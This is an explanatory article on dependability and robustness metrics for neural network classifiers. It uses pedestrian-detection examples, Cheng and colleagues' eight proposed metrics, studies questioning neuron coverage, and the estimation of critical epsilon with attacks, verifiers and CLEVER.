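# Dependability metrics for neural networks and what a single robustness score can summarise

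## What dependability means and how a robustness score is built

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Given a photograph, it computes a score for each class, such as pedestrian, vehicle or background, and returns the class with the highest score. Engineers now put classifiers into products where a wrong answer can injure someone, such as a car's emergency brakes, so they need to know how far they can rely on these classifiers. Dependability metrics are meant to measure this. Most of them condense the network's behaviour on individual inputs into a single number.

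The first measure of a network is usually accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly. But accuracy describes only the test inputs, and the inputs that arrive in use will differ from them. A perturbation is a change to an input, whether it comes from noise, weather, rewording or an attacker. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) divides perturbations into two families. Adversarial perturbations are deliberate, made by searching for the small change that does the most damage. Corruptions such as blur, rain or a shift in brightness have natural causes and are not tuned to fool the network. A perturbation can make a network less confident well before it changes the answer. In *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a suite of eight metrics, a standard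 attack on a picture of a car lowered the network's probability for "car" from 0.91 to 0.69. "Car" was still the most likely class, but by a much smaller margin.

Testing every possible input would show whether a network is dependable, and for a very small problem this can be done. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) points out that if a network can only ever meet D distinct situations, D tests are enough. In most applications the situations can't all be listed, because quantities like speed and distance vary continuously or because the list is endless. The number of possible digital images is finite but far too large to test. A greyscale frame of 752 by 480 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, can take 256^360,960 different values, a number with more than 869,000 digits. Testing everything that can happen inside the network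 is impractical for the same reason. Engineers often test conventional software by exercising its branches, but Cheng and colleagues note that a network's branches can multiply exponentially with the number of neurons, its elementary computing units. One layer of 256 neurons, each on or off, has 2^256 possible patterns.

Engineers can test a sample of inputs and infer how the network behaves on the rest, or they can run a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within a given size changes the network's answer. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but only those close to the one input it starts from.

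### Dependability and its neighbours

The vocabulary comes from an older field. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, wrote definitions meant to fit any computing system, from a single logic gate to a network with human operators. On their original definition, a system is dependable if it can provide a service that people have good grounds to trust. Since every real system fails now and then, that leaves open when to withdraw the trust, and they added a second definition to supply the criterion: dependability is the ability of a system to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. (They write "and" in one place and "or" in another. "Or" is the sensible reading. A brake that rarely fails but kills when it does and a brake that jolts its driver every morning should both be able to flunk.)

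Testing a network cannot by itself show that it is dependable, because someone must also decide how many failures, and of what kind, are acceptable for the application.

In this definition, a failure occurs in the service that the whole system delivers to its users. A wrong answer from a network inside the system is called an error, and it may or may not lead to a failure. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, an experimental pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Its radar finds an object on a collision course, a network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian, and an anomaly detector and a set of common-sense rules check the decision before the car brakes. The camera delivers ten frames a second and the radar triggers the check when a collision is less than four seconds away, so the car may still brake in time if the network misses the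 pedestrian in one frame. Several misses in a row could cause a collision, and a coat that makes the network miss a pedestrian in one frame will probably do the same in the next. The developers therefore require that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the network miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame.

Avižienis and colleagues use dependability as an umbrella term for availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Accuracy is not on their list. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Robustness is a secondary attribute, which they define as dependability with respect to external faults, those that originate outside the system.

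A pedestrian detector can illustrate the differences between accuracy, robustness, reliability, safety and dependability. Its accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly. It is robust if the label stays correct when the same person puts on a different coat or a street lamp goes out. It is reliable if it keeps working correctly over a stated period on the kind of road it was designed for. It is safe if its mistakes, which include both missing pedestrians and detecting ones who aren't there, do not maim or kill. The SMIRK developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but one where the driver can still brake, whereas the driver can do nothing when the car brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there. The detector is dependable if its failures of every kind stay within what people have agreed to accept.

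A system can have one of these properties in full and lack another entirely. A detector that switches itself off at dusk causes no ghost braking at night but also provides no service, which illustrates why Avižienis and colleagues list availability and safety as attributes that can conflict. Under a common technical definition, a network is robust at an input if it gives the same answer for everything within a set distance of that input. A network that answers "background" to every picture is perfectly robust by this definition, although it detects nothing.

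Researchers and standards bodies use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Wang and colleagues found that a draft standard, ISO/IEC 25059, classifies robustness as part of reliability, while a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, classifies reliability as part of robustness. They also found researchers using "robustness" and "safety" interchangeably, even using the name "maximum safety radius" for the distance within which a network's answer stays the same. Confusing robustness with safety is the problem to watch for, because readers could mistake a result about pixels for a result about injuries.

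### A pedestrian on a dark road

Road tests show how much performance can depend on the conditions. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, reports that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) drove three 2023 SUVs at 40 km/h towards a mannequin on a crossing and varied its clothing and the street lighting. The Subaru hit it in 2% of trials, the Honda in 84% and the Mazda in 88%. The collision rate pooled over all 167 trials was 59%, which is not close to the rate for any of the three cars.

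The table shows the average share of its speed that each of the two weaker cars lost before impact when using low beams, with the Honda listed first and the Mazda second.

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% / 30% | 9% / 31% | 39% / 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% / 53% | 0% / 58% | 0% / 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| White | 0% / 38% | 95% / 33% | 62% / 32% |

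The strips follow a pattern similar to the one on roadworkers' outfits, which helps human drivers recognise a moving person. Neither car slowed for the dummy wearing them, although the Honda had earned an "advanced" night-time rating from IIHS. The standard IIHS test puts the dummy in a black shirt and blue trousers, and Kidd and Spivey suspect that standard mannequins encourage narrowly designed software. They tested the cars from the outside, so we can't tell from these trials how much of the failure came from a classifier and how much from a camera. Night-time performance has improved since the earliest systems. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that avoidance in tests by the motoring association AAA rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The effect of high-visibility clothing remained erratic, ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss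 of detection.

### The choices behind a score

A buyer who wants one figure per car from these trials has to decide what to measure in each trial, which variations to include, how to combine the results, how to weight them, how to state the uncertainty, and whether to count anything besides robustness. Building any robustness score for a neural network requires the same six choices.

The choice of what to measure at a single input already affects the ranking. The Honda does slightly better than the Mazda on collisions, but the Mazda does much better on average speed reduction (41% against 22% over all trials), and speed at impact matters a good deal to the pedestrian. For a classifier, one can measure whether the answer stays correct under perturbations of a fixed size, how far the confidence drops (0.22 for the picture of the car), or the largest perturbation size up to which the answer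 stays correct, called the input's critical epsilon.

Whoever builds the score must then choose which perturbations to include. Kidd and Spivey varied coats and lamps but left out rain and children. Researchers who work with images usually limit perturbations by a norm, which measures how much two images differ. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a defence built for one norm failed against attacks under another, and other work showing that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to spatial changes such as rotation.

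Aggregation is the rule that turns many results into one number. A plain mean over the twelve conditions in the table gives the Honda 17% and the Mazda 35%, but it hides the roadworker result. The minimum gives both cars 0% because of the strips, without showing any of the other results.

A plain mean also treats all twelve conditions as equally common, which they surely are not. The Mazda would win by 84% to 39% if pedestrians wore black and every crossing had 20 lux, but the Honda would win by 95% to 33% if they wore white under 10 lux. Weighting the conditions by how common they are requires an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. O'Brien and colleagues imagine testing a car's perception network in Palo Alto and then operating it in Seattle. Weather records alone would be enough to reweight the old test results for Seattle, provided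 that the tests had covered every relevant condition at least once. Weights can also account for harm, and the same paper counts failures that hurt someone separately from failures that only leave a task undone.

For many scores these first four choices fit on one line:

S = Σ w(x) · m(x, Δ)

The sum runs over the test inputs x, Δ is the set of permitted perturbations, m is the measurement at one input, and the weights w add up to one. If all inputs have equal weight, and m is 1 when the network classifies x correctly under every perturbation in Δ and 0 otherwise, then S is robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a chosen size.

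S is still an estimate from a sample, so it should be reported with its uncertainty. The Honda collided in 46 of 55 trials (84%) and the Mazda in 52 of 59 (88%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials per condition in each crossing direction, stopped early when a car repeatedly failed to respond, and sensibly drew no statistical inferences.

The last choice is whether to include other attributes in the score. None of these trials had an empty road, so a car that braked for everything would have had the highest score. A penalty for ghost braking would fix that, but it would require deciding how many ghost brakings count as much as one failure to brake for a pedestrian. The list of candidate attributes can get long. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) propose six dimensions in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*: consistency, robustness, predictability,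 safety, recoverability and governability.

### Why people want one number

People have mostly good reasons for wanting a single score, even though it hides many decisions. Two networks are easier to compare on one score than on a table of twelve conditions, and Avižienis and colleagues name comparing competing systems as a main purpose of a dependability benchmark. A team choosing among hundreds of candidate designs also needs a way to rank them, preferably one that a computer can apply unattended.

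Developers can also use a number as a pass/fail threshold. The SMIRK developers required their network to identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres, and to miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres. They wrote separate robustness requirements for pose, size and appearance, but without numerical thresholds.

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on a European Commission page, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring both. Suppliers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to help define "appropriate" robustness in measurable terms by connecting the legal wording to machine-learning research.

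In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues found no consensus on how to measure dependability and listed unified measures as future work. In 2026, Pan and colleagues still found no agreed definition of failure for AI systems. They argue that average benchmark accuracy measures a system's capability but does not establish its reliability, because a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions.

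A single robustness score may justify some of these uses but not others, because they require different evidence. Ranking two networks requires giving both the same test, one that resembles the job. Accepting a network requires a link between its score and a tolerable rate of harm, and that link is often weak. For example, the 93% figure in SMIRK came from a worked example in AMLAS, a published method for arguing that machine-learning components are safe, and the developers then checked in simulation that it suited their system. A regulator who reads a declared figure also depends on choices that the supplier may have made alone.

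## Eight metrics proposed for neural network dependability

Cheng and colleagues proposed their eight metrics with driving functions in mind. Four of the five worked at fortiss, a Bavarian research institute, and the fifth at the car-parts maker DENSO. The metrics are meant to measure four attributes. Robustness is resistance to distortion and attack. Interpretability is how well engineers can understand what the network has learned. Completeness means that the training data covered all important scenarios, and correctness means that the network perceives without errors. Completeness is a property of the data set rather than the network, but it belongs in the suite because engineers have little reason to trust a network in conditions absent from its training data.

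The table lists the metrics, the attributes they relate to and the best value each can take.

| Metric | Attributes | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | completeness, correctness | 1 |
| Neuron k-activation | completeness, correctness | 1 |
| Neuron activation pattern | robustness, completeness, interpretability | 0 |
| Adversarial confidence loss | robustness, correctness | 0 |
| Scenario-based performance degradation | completeness, correctness | depends on the measure |
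| Interpretation precision | interpretability, correctness | 1 |
| Occlusion sensitivity | robustness, interpretability | 0 |
| Weighted confusion | correctness | 0 |

### Counting scenarios and neurons

Scenario coverage measures how varied a data set is. An engineer lists the operating conditions, lists the values each can take, and labels every image accordingly. In the paper's example the weather is sunny, cloudy or rainy, the surface is stone, mud or tarmac, and the road is straight or curvy. That makes 18 full combinations, and the number grows exponentially as the engineer adds conditions. The metric therefore counts pairs of values:

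scenario coverage = pairs that occur in the data / all possible pairs

There are 3 × 3 pairs of weather and surface, 3 × 2 of weather and road shape, and 3 × 2 of surface and road shape, or 21 in all. An image of a sunny, straight stone road fills three of these cells, and an image of a rainy, curvy tarmac road fills three others, so the two images together score 6/21. A third image, of a cloudy, curvy mud road, raises the score to 9/21, whereas a second sunny, straight stone road would have added nothing. (The paper once prints the denominator as 2+6+6, a slip for the 9+6+6 that it uses afterwards.)

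A high value means only that most pairs of conditions occur at least once. Nine well-chosen images could fill all 21 cells while half of the 18 full combinations never appeared, and a cell with one image counts as much as a cell with ten thousand. The score also depends on which conditions the engineer lists. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) computed the metric for images used to test a network that marks railway tracks. The images covered 712 of 714 pairs, but the weather labels did not include fog. When they added artificial fog to the same images, the average overlap between the regions the network marked and the true regions fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

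Neuron k-activation applies the same counting inside the network. The engineer picks a layer of c neurons and records which of them each input switches on. For k = 2, the table has one cell for every on/off combination of every pair of neurons, and in general

neuron k-activation = occupied cells / (C(c, k) · 2^k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of c. A layer of 256 neurons has 130,560 cells for k = 2, which is manageable, unlike the 2^256 patterns of the whole layer. A high value means that the inputs have put the neurons through most of their joint states. The scale does not start at zero, however. A single image puts every pair into exactly one of its four states, so it already fills a quarter of the table.

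The neuron activation pattern metric looks for outliers among images of the same scenario. The engineer sorts the images into groups by how many neurons of the chosen layer they switch on and finds the largest group, j. Then

neuron activation pattern = images outside groups j−1, j and j+1 / all images

If 88 of 100 images of a sunny, straight road fall into the largest group or its two neighbours, the value is 0.12. Cheng and colleagues expect similar scenes to switch on similar numbers of neurons, so a high value is a reason to investigate. But the metric compares only how many neurons switch on, so two images that switch on entirely different sets of fifty neurons land in the same group.

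### Losing confidence

The adversarial confidence loss is the suite's most direct measure of robustness. It needs a set of test images In, a limit ε on the size of the perturbation, and a list of perturbation methods T₁ to Tₙ. These can range from simple rotation to attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. For each image, the engineer computes how much each method changes the network's output for the correct class, keeps the worst change, and then averages over the images:

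adversarial confidence loss = (1/|In|) · Σ minᵢ [NN(Tᵢ(in, ε)) − NN(in)]

The worst change for the car picture from the previous section is −0.22. Values close to zero are good, and strongly negative values mean that the listed methods greatly reduce confidence.

The formula takes the worst case over perturbations but the mean over images, so the average can mask a large drop on a few images. Suppose that confidence falls by 0.02 on 95 of 100 images and by 0.90 on the other five. The metric is −0.064, the same as for a network that loses 0.064 on every image. An engineer would probably accept the second network and worry about the first, especially if the five images all showed pedestrians in dark coats. The size of a confidence drop also doesn't reliably show whether the predicted class changed. The car kept its label, but an image that starts at 0.52 can change class after a much smaller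 drop.

Cheng and colleagues only sketch the scenario-based performance degradation metric. An engineer takes an ordinary measure, such as accuracy or the mean time between failures, and either reports it separately for each scenario or discounts it for missing scenarios, possibly using scenario coverage as the discount factor. Separate reporting keeps information that an average would lose. The discount is harder to defend because multiplying an accuracy of 95% by a coverage of 9/21, for example, gives 41%, which is neither the share of images classified correctly nor an estimate of accuracy in the missing scenarios.

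### Which pixels the answer depends on

Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity use the same procedure. The engineer covers a small part of the image, records the probability the network then gives to the correct class, and repeats this for every position. A position is "hot" if the probability falls below a chosen threshold. The engineer also needs an outline of the object to know which positions cover part of it.

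The paper illustrates this with a pedestrian who takes up 30 positions. Nine positions in the image are hot, and five of those lie on the pedestrian:

interpretation precision = hot positions on the object / all hot positions = 5/9

occlusion sensitivity = hot positions on the object / all positions on the object = 5/30

High interpretation precision means that the network's answer depends mainly on the object itself. At a precision of 5/9, almost half of the hot positions are in the background, which can happen when the pedestrians in the training data all stand in similar surroundings. In a real street photograph, Cheng and colleagues found that the network recognised a red car mostly from the car, but many of the hot positions for a person in front of it were outside the person.

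A high occlusion sensitivity means that the network could miss the object when any one of many small parts is covered. The value here is low, at 5/30, but all five hot positions are on the head, so the network could miss a pedestrian whose head is behind a signpost. The fraction would be the same if the five positions were scattered over the body, and Cheng and colleagues advise engineers to check where they are. Both metrics also change with the threshold. If no position is hot, occlusion sensitivity is 0, the best possible score, and interpretation precision is 0/0, which is undefined.

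### Mistakes of different severity

The last metric, weighted confusion, penalises some misclassifications more than others. In the paper's severity table, the rows show the true class, the columns show the class the network predicted, and more plus signs mean a more dangerous mistake.

| Really there | Answer: pedestrian | Answer: vehicle | Answer: background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | correct | ++ | ++++ |
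| Vehicle | + | correct | +++ |
| Background | + | + | correct |

Mistaking a pedestrian for background gets the heaviest penalty because pedestrians have no protection and the mistake can easily threaten a life. A high total penalty means many mistakes, severe mistakes or both.

The paper does not convert the plus signs into numbers, and the choice of conversion can determine which network scores better. Suppose one network misses a single pedestrian while another reports six pedestrians who aren't there. If each plus sign counts as one point, the first network has the lower penalty, 4 points against 6. If each additional plus sign multiplies the penalty by ten, the first network's penalty rises to 1,000 points while the second's stays at 6. The order of the penalties is also debatable. Phantom pedestrians get only one plus sign, although they can cause the ghost braking that worried the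 developers of SMIRK. A later section covers weights derived from a probability model.

Cheng and colleagues give no rule for combining the eight metrics into one score. Such a rule would have to add properties of the data to properties of the network and decide how many points of interpretation precision make up for a missed pedestrian. They also did not check any of the metrics against failures, so the paper contains no evidence that a network with better values fails less often. They call the set complete in the introduction, but in the outlook they describe "a complete and validated set" as the ultimate goal.

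### The metrics in use

Soon afterwards, *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) described an open-source toolbox that computes several of the metrics and places the results in a diagram of a safety argument. The toolbox also contains a verifier and a monitor that warns when an input produces a pattern of active neurons that never occurred in training.

The example of scenario coverage uses six photographs of one stretch of motorway near Munich and five conditions, including weather, time of day and lane. The photographs cover 6 of the 72 full combinations, or 8%, but 32 of the 57 pairs, or 56%. The kit then suggests that the next photograph show the inner lane of a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night, which would cover seven more pairs. This is probably the metric's most practical feature, since collecting a specific missing scenario is more useful to a team than driving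 more kilometres.

The kit also reports the largest loss of confidence for each kind of perturbation alongside the average, which exposes severe losses on a few images that the average could hide. For a network that classifies German traffic signs, even the largest loss from haze and fog was close to zero, while snow and FGSM caused severe losses. Gaussian noise, a random disturbance of every pixel, cut the network's confidence in one sign from 100% to 16.6%.

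The most prominent application was at Audi, which used a proprietary version of the kit in work on a component for highway driving at automation level 3, where the car drives itself but a human must take over on request. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg write in their abstract that the kit helped to improve the component's quality, and in the main text that it helped to understand it. They give no measurements, so the Audi case shows little more than that a carmaker found the kit worth trying.

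Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) describe two projects in much more detail in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*. In one, the company Ubotica trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Neuron coverage of the chosen layer rose early in training and then fell. For diseased eyes and k = 1, it was 61% after the first pass through the training data, 84% after the twentieth and 59% after the 110th. The developers concluded that the network had more neurons than it needed, although low coverage would normally suggest that the test images lack variety. Removing 74% of the network's channels, which are groups of neurons that apply the same filter, cut prediction time by more than half. Accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 63.0% to 59.1%, but the healthy majority masked this loss in the overall accuracy,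 which went from 77.0% to 76.9%.

The perturbation results also differed by class. Gaussian noise reduced the network's confidence by about 50% on diseased eyes and 10% on healthy ones. Salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots over the image, reduced it by about 5% on diseased eyes and 80% on healthy ones. The developers guessed that Gaussian noise obscures real lesions and that the dots look like small lesions. This is plausible, and they could not have inferred it from a single average over both classes. The monitor flagged 27 test images with unfamiliar neuron patterns. The network misclassified nine of these, all with confidence of 92% or more, so any metric based on confidence should be treated with caution.

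The other project was a system by the company ISSD that detects pedestrians and stopped vehicles in road tunnels. The standard network lost 95% of its confidence on average under each of six kinds of noise. After retraining with noisy images, the best model still lost between 92% and 94.5%. Neuron coverage for k = 2 was 25.39% with 40 images and 25.58% with 509. A single image gives 25%, so both figures are close to the minimum. The cell counts imply that only two of the layer's 255 neurons changed state across the 40 images and only three across the 509. The team again took low coverage as a reason to shrink the network, but it could equally mean that tunnel images look alike or that the layer was a poor choice.

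On a 32-minute test video, ISSD's finished system found all 97 stopped vehicles and all 186 pedestrians. The old system had missed 19 vehicles and six pedestrians and raised about twice as many false alarms. But the old system used conventional image processing, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of switching to a neural network. Neither company built a second version without the kit. The two projects therefore show that developers can compute the metrics and get ideas from them, but not that better values lead to fewer failures. Four years later, Sahu and Carlan wrote that there was still no indication of how such metrics help to detect or reduce defects.

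Sahu and Carlan's own experiment with stop signs shows why the question is difficult. They generated artificial images to produce all the neuron combinations missing from the test set. The network failed to recognise 98.33% of these images as stop signs, compared with 3.33% of the original images. However, images generated to produce unusual neuron activity may look like nothing a car will ever meet, so the weakness that coverage seems to have exposed may not matter on the road.

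### Does neuron coverage find faults?

Researchers have examined neuron coverage far more closely than the other metrics in the suite. Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepXplore* (2017) as a counterpart to code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests execute. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input. Neuron k-activation with k = 1 is similar but also counts the "off" states.

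Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) write in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour and so left less room for undetected bugs. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 test images from a standard set of handwritten digits activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave much of the networks' behaviour untested. Cheng and colleagues were already sceptical of neuron coverage in 2018, because a single neuron's activation usually has no strong connection to the network's result.

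Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, modified two standard attacks to also activate more neurons, and used them to generate 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. At each of four coverage thresholds, for every network and attack, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the network's answers more skewed towards certain classes. In one case, they started with equal numbers of all ten digits and raised coverage by about 40%, after which 45% of the network's answers were "8", a digit that already activates many neurons.

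Changing only the threshold t greatly changes neuron coverage. Averaged over the eight networks, the original images covered 86% of neurons at t = 0 and 1.2% at t = 0.75.

The negative correlations may partly reflect effort diverted from fooling the network, because the modified attacks also had coverage as a goal. They succeeded 65% of the time with no weight on coverage, but only 35% with the heaviest weight. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they "do not claim that NC is useless". They warn against using it as a target when generating tests, and their evidence for this is strong.

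Other studies reached similar conclusions. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found by the search for adversarial inputs that accompanied it. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) distinguishes structural coverage, which counts parts of the network, from measures of how differently the network behaves on test and training data. Structural coverage generally did not track test effectiveness, but the other measures did for more than half of the networks and data sets studied.

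In the most recent test, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used language models to separate the effect of errors from the effect of adding more inputs. They took 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and added either 5,000 versions with harmless changes or 5,000 versions with changes that made the model fail. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" left the answer intact, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it. Averaged over seven coverage criteria, the texts that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the harmless ones. For one family of models, the share of neurons pushed outside their training range rose by 0.216 with harmless changes and by 0.221 with harmful ones. Many of these differences were statistically significant, but they are far too small to help find errors. The models were small by current standards, with at most 7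 billion parameters.

Some defenders of coverage reply that it helps in judging test data. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports six coverage metrics so that engineers can compare them and inspect the network's internals. Ren and colleagues found some support for using coverage to judge test data. When they compared varied sets of texts with sets padded with altered copies of a few texts, coverage ranked the sets correctly in 44 of 56 cases.

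Other defenders blame the early criteria and propose better ones. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues argued that thresholds discard information and that neurons should not be treated as independent. Their criterion, NLC, measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons spread and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC creates new problems. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing produces less coverage. Yuan and colleagues had proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. In experiments, changing only the order lowered the value by up to 10.42%.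 NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also question how Yuan and colleagues evaluated NLC, because the evaluation assumes that a more varied test set must have higher coverage, and they consider coverage and variety different things. Ren and colleagues used the same evaluation method, so the objection also applies to their 44 of 56 cases. It matters a great deal if an engineer wants to offer high coverage as evidence of thorough testing, but little if the aim is only to catch a repetitive test set.

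## Measuring robustness at a single input

Neuron coverage describes a set of tests, and the adversarial confidence loss describes the damage at a perturbation size that the engineer fixes in advance. The critical epsilon belongs to a single input, and the engineer does not have to choose a size beforehand. For an input x₀ with correct class c, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, define it as

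ε*(x₀) = the largest ε such that the network answers c for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a picture of a pedestrian has a critical epsilon of 0.01 under the L∞ norm. Then no change of up to 0.01 per pixel, or about two and a half of 256 brightness levels, can make the network miss the pedestrian, but some slightly larger change will. Many papers instead report the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong answer. The two numbers are practically identical in theory, but people estimate them in different ways, and the estimates can differ widely.

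The double bars stand for a norm, and a critical epsilon is meaningful only if we know which one. The L2 norm is one case of the Lp norm, ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which for p = 1 adds up the sizes of the changes. Researchers also use an "L0 norm", the number of pixels that change at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each or 1,000 pixels by 8. The single-pixel change is by far the largest of these under the L∞ norm (1.0, against about 0.1 and 0.03) but the smallest under the L0 norm.

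### Attacks and verifiers

An attack can only give an upper bound on the critical epsilon. If it finds a perturbation of size 0.02 that makes the network fail, the critical epsilon is at most 0.02, and a better attack may later find one of size 0.015. If it finds nothing, the search may have missed a perturbation that would make the network fail.

A verifier gives a lower bound. If it proves that no perturbation of size 0.01 or less changes the answer, the critical epsilon is at least 0.01. Many verifiers work through the network layer by layer and compute a region that contains every value the perturbed inputs could produce. If the final region contains no wrong answer, the proof is finished. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the region also includes values that no real input produces. A complete verifier goes on to split the problem into smaller cases until it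 finds either a proof or a failing input, called a counterexample. This can take extremely long. (A proof can also fail on a real computer if the verifier ignores rounding, as *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows.)

Binary search can narrow the gap between the bounds because a proof at one perturbation size also holds at every smaller size, and a counterexample at one size is also a counterexample at every larger size. Each query to the verifier can therefore rule out about half of the remaining range. If the true critical epsilon is 0.0035, for example, the verifier will find a proof at 0.003 and a counterexample at 0.005, and the engineer records 0.003 as the lower bound.

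Bosman and colleagues did this for 12 small networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set. They used a grid of 200 sizes between 0.001 and 0.399 and ran two queries at a time, so that the first to finish could make the other unnecessary. On the training images, this took an average of 12 queries and almost two hours per image. They obtained a lower bound for all 2,301 combinations of network and image, but in 61 cases a query ran out of time or memory and left a gap wider than one step of the grid. For some networks trained on colour photographs and traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give precise results, and verifiers can't yet handle the largest networks at all.

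Verifiers are still improving. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) applies the same kind of binary search to transformers, the type of network behind language models. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes an L0-norm verifier that settled 99.8% of its test problems when three pixels could change, but only 86.6% when five could.

### CLEVER

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the lower bound for networks that were too large to verify. They called the score CLEVER, for "Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness".

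The calculation starts with the margin between two classes, which is the network's score for its predicted class c minus its score for a rival class j:

g(x₀) = f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)

The rival overtakes when the margin falls to zero. How soon that can happen depends on the local Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the margin can change anywhere within a distance R of the input. If the margin is 6 and can fall by at most 3 per unit of perturbation, a perturbation needs a size of at least 2 to close it. In general, the rival can't overtake within a distance of

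min(g(x₀) / L, R)

This is a theorem, so knowing L would give a true lower bound. L is the largest norm of the margin's gradient in the region. The gradient describes how the margin responds to a small change in each pixel. If the perturbation is measured in the Lp norm, the gradient is measured in the Lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Computing the gradient at one point is easy, but finding its largest norm in a region with thousands of dimensions is not.

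Weng and colleagues therefore estimate L from random samples. They draw 500 batches of 1,024 points around the input, compute the gradient norm at each point and keep the largest value from each batch. Even the largest of these 500 values will probably fall short of the true maximum, so they extrapolate using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. According to this theory, if the distribution of the maxima of large batches settles into a stable shape, it must belong to one of three families. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima, take its upper end as their estimate of L, and divide the margin by it. They repeat this for every rival class, and the smallest result is the CLEVER score.

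The reverse Weibull distribution fitted the samples well for nearly all images, and most scores were lower than the perturbations that attacks had found, as they should be. For a standard MNIST network, the average score was 0.72 in the L2 norm, and the strongest attack needed an average perturbation of 1.50.

But some of the scores were clearly too high. For a small network trained on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the average score against the most likely rival class was 0.599, although an attack had reached that class with an average perturbation of 0.262. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score was higher than the L2 size of a successful attack's perturbation on up to 25% of images. Weng and colleagues say the excess on these images was fairly small, but any excess means the score is not a lower bound.

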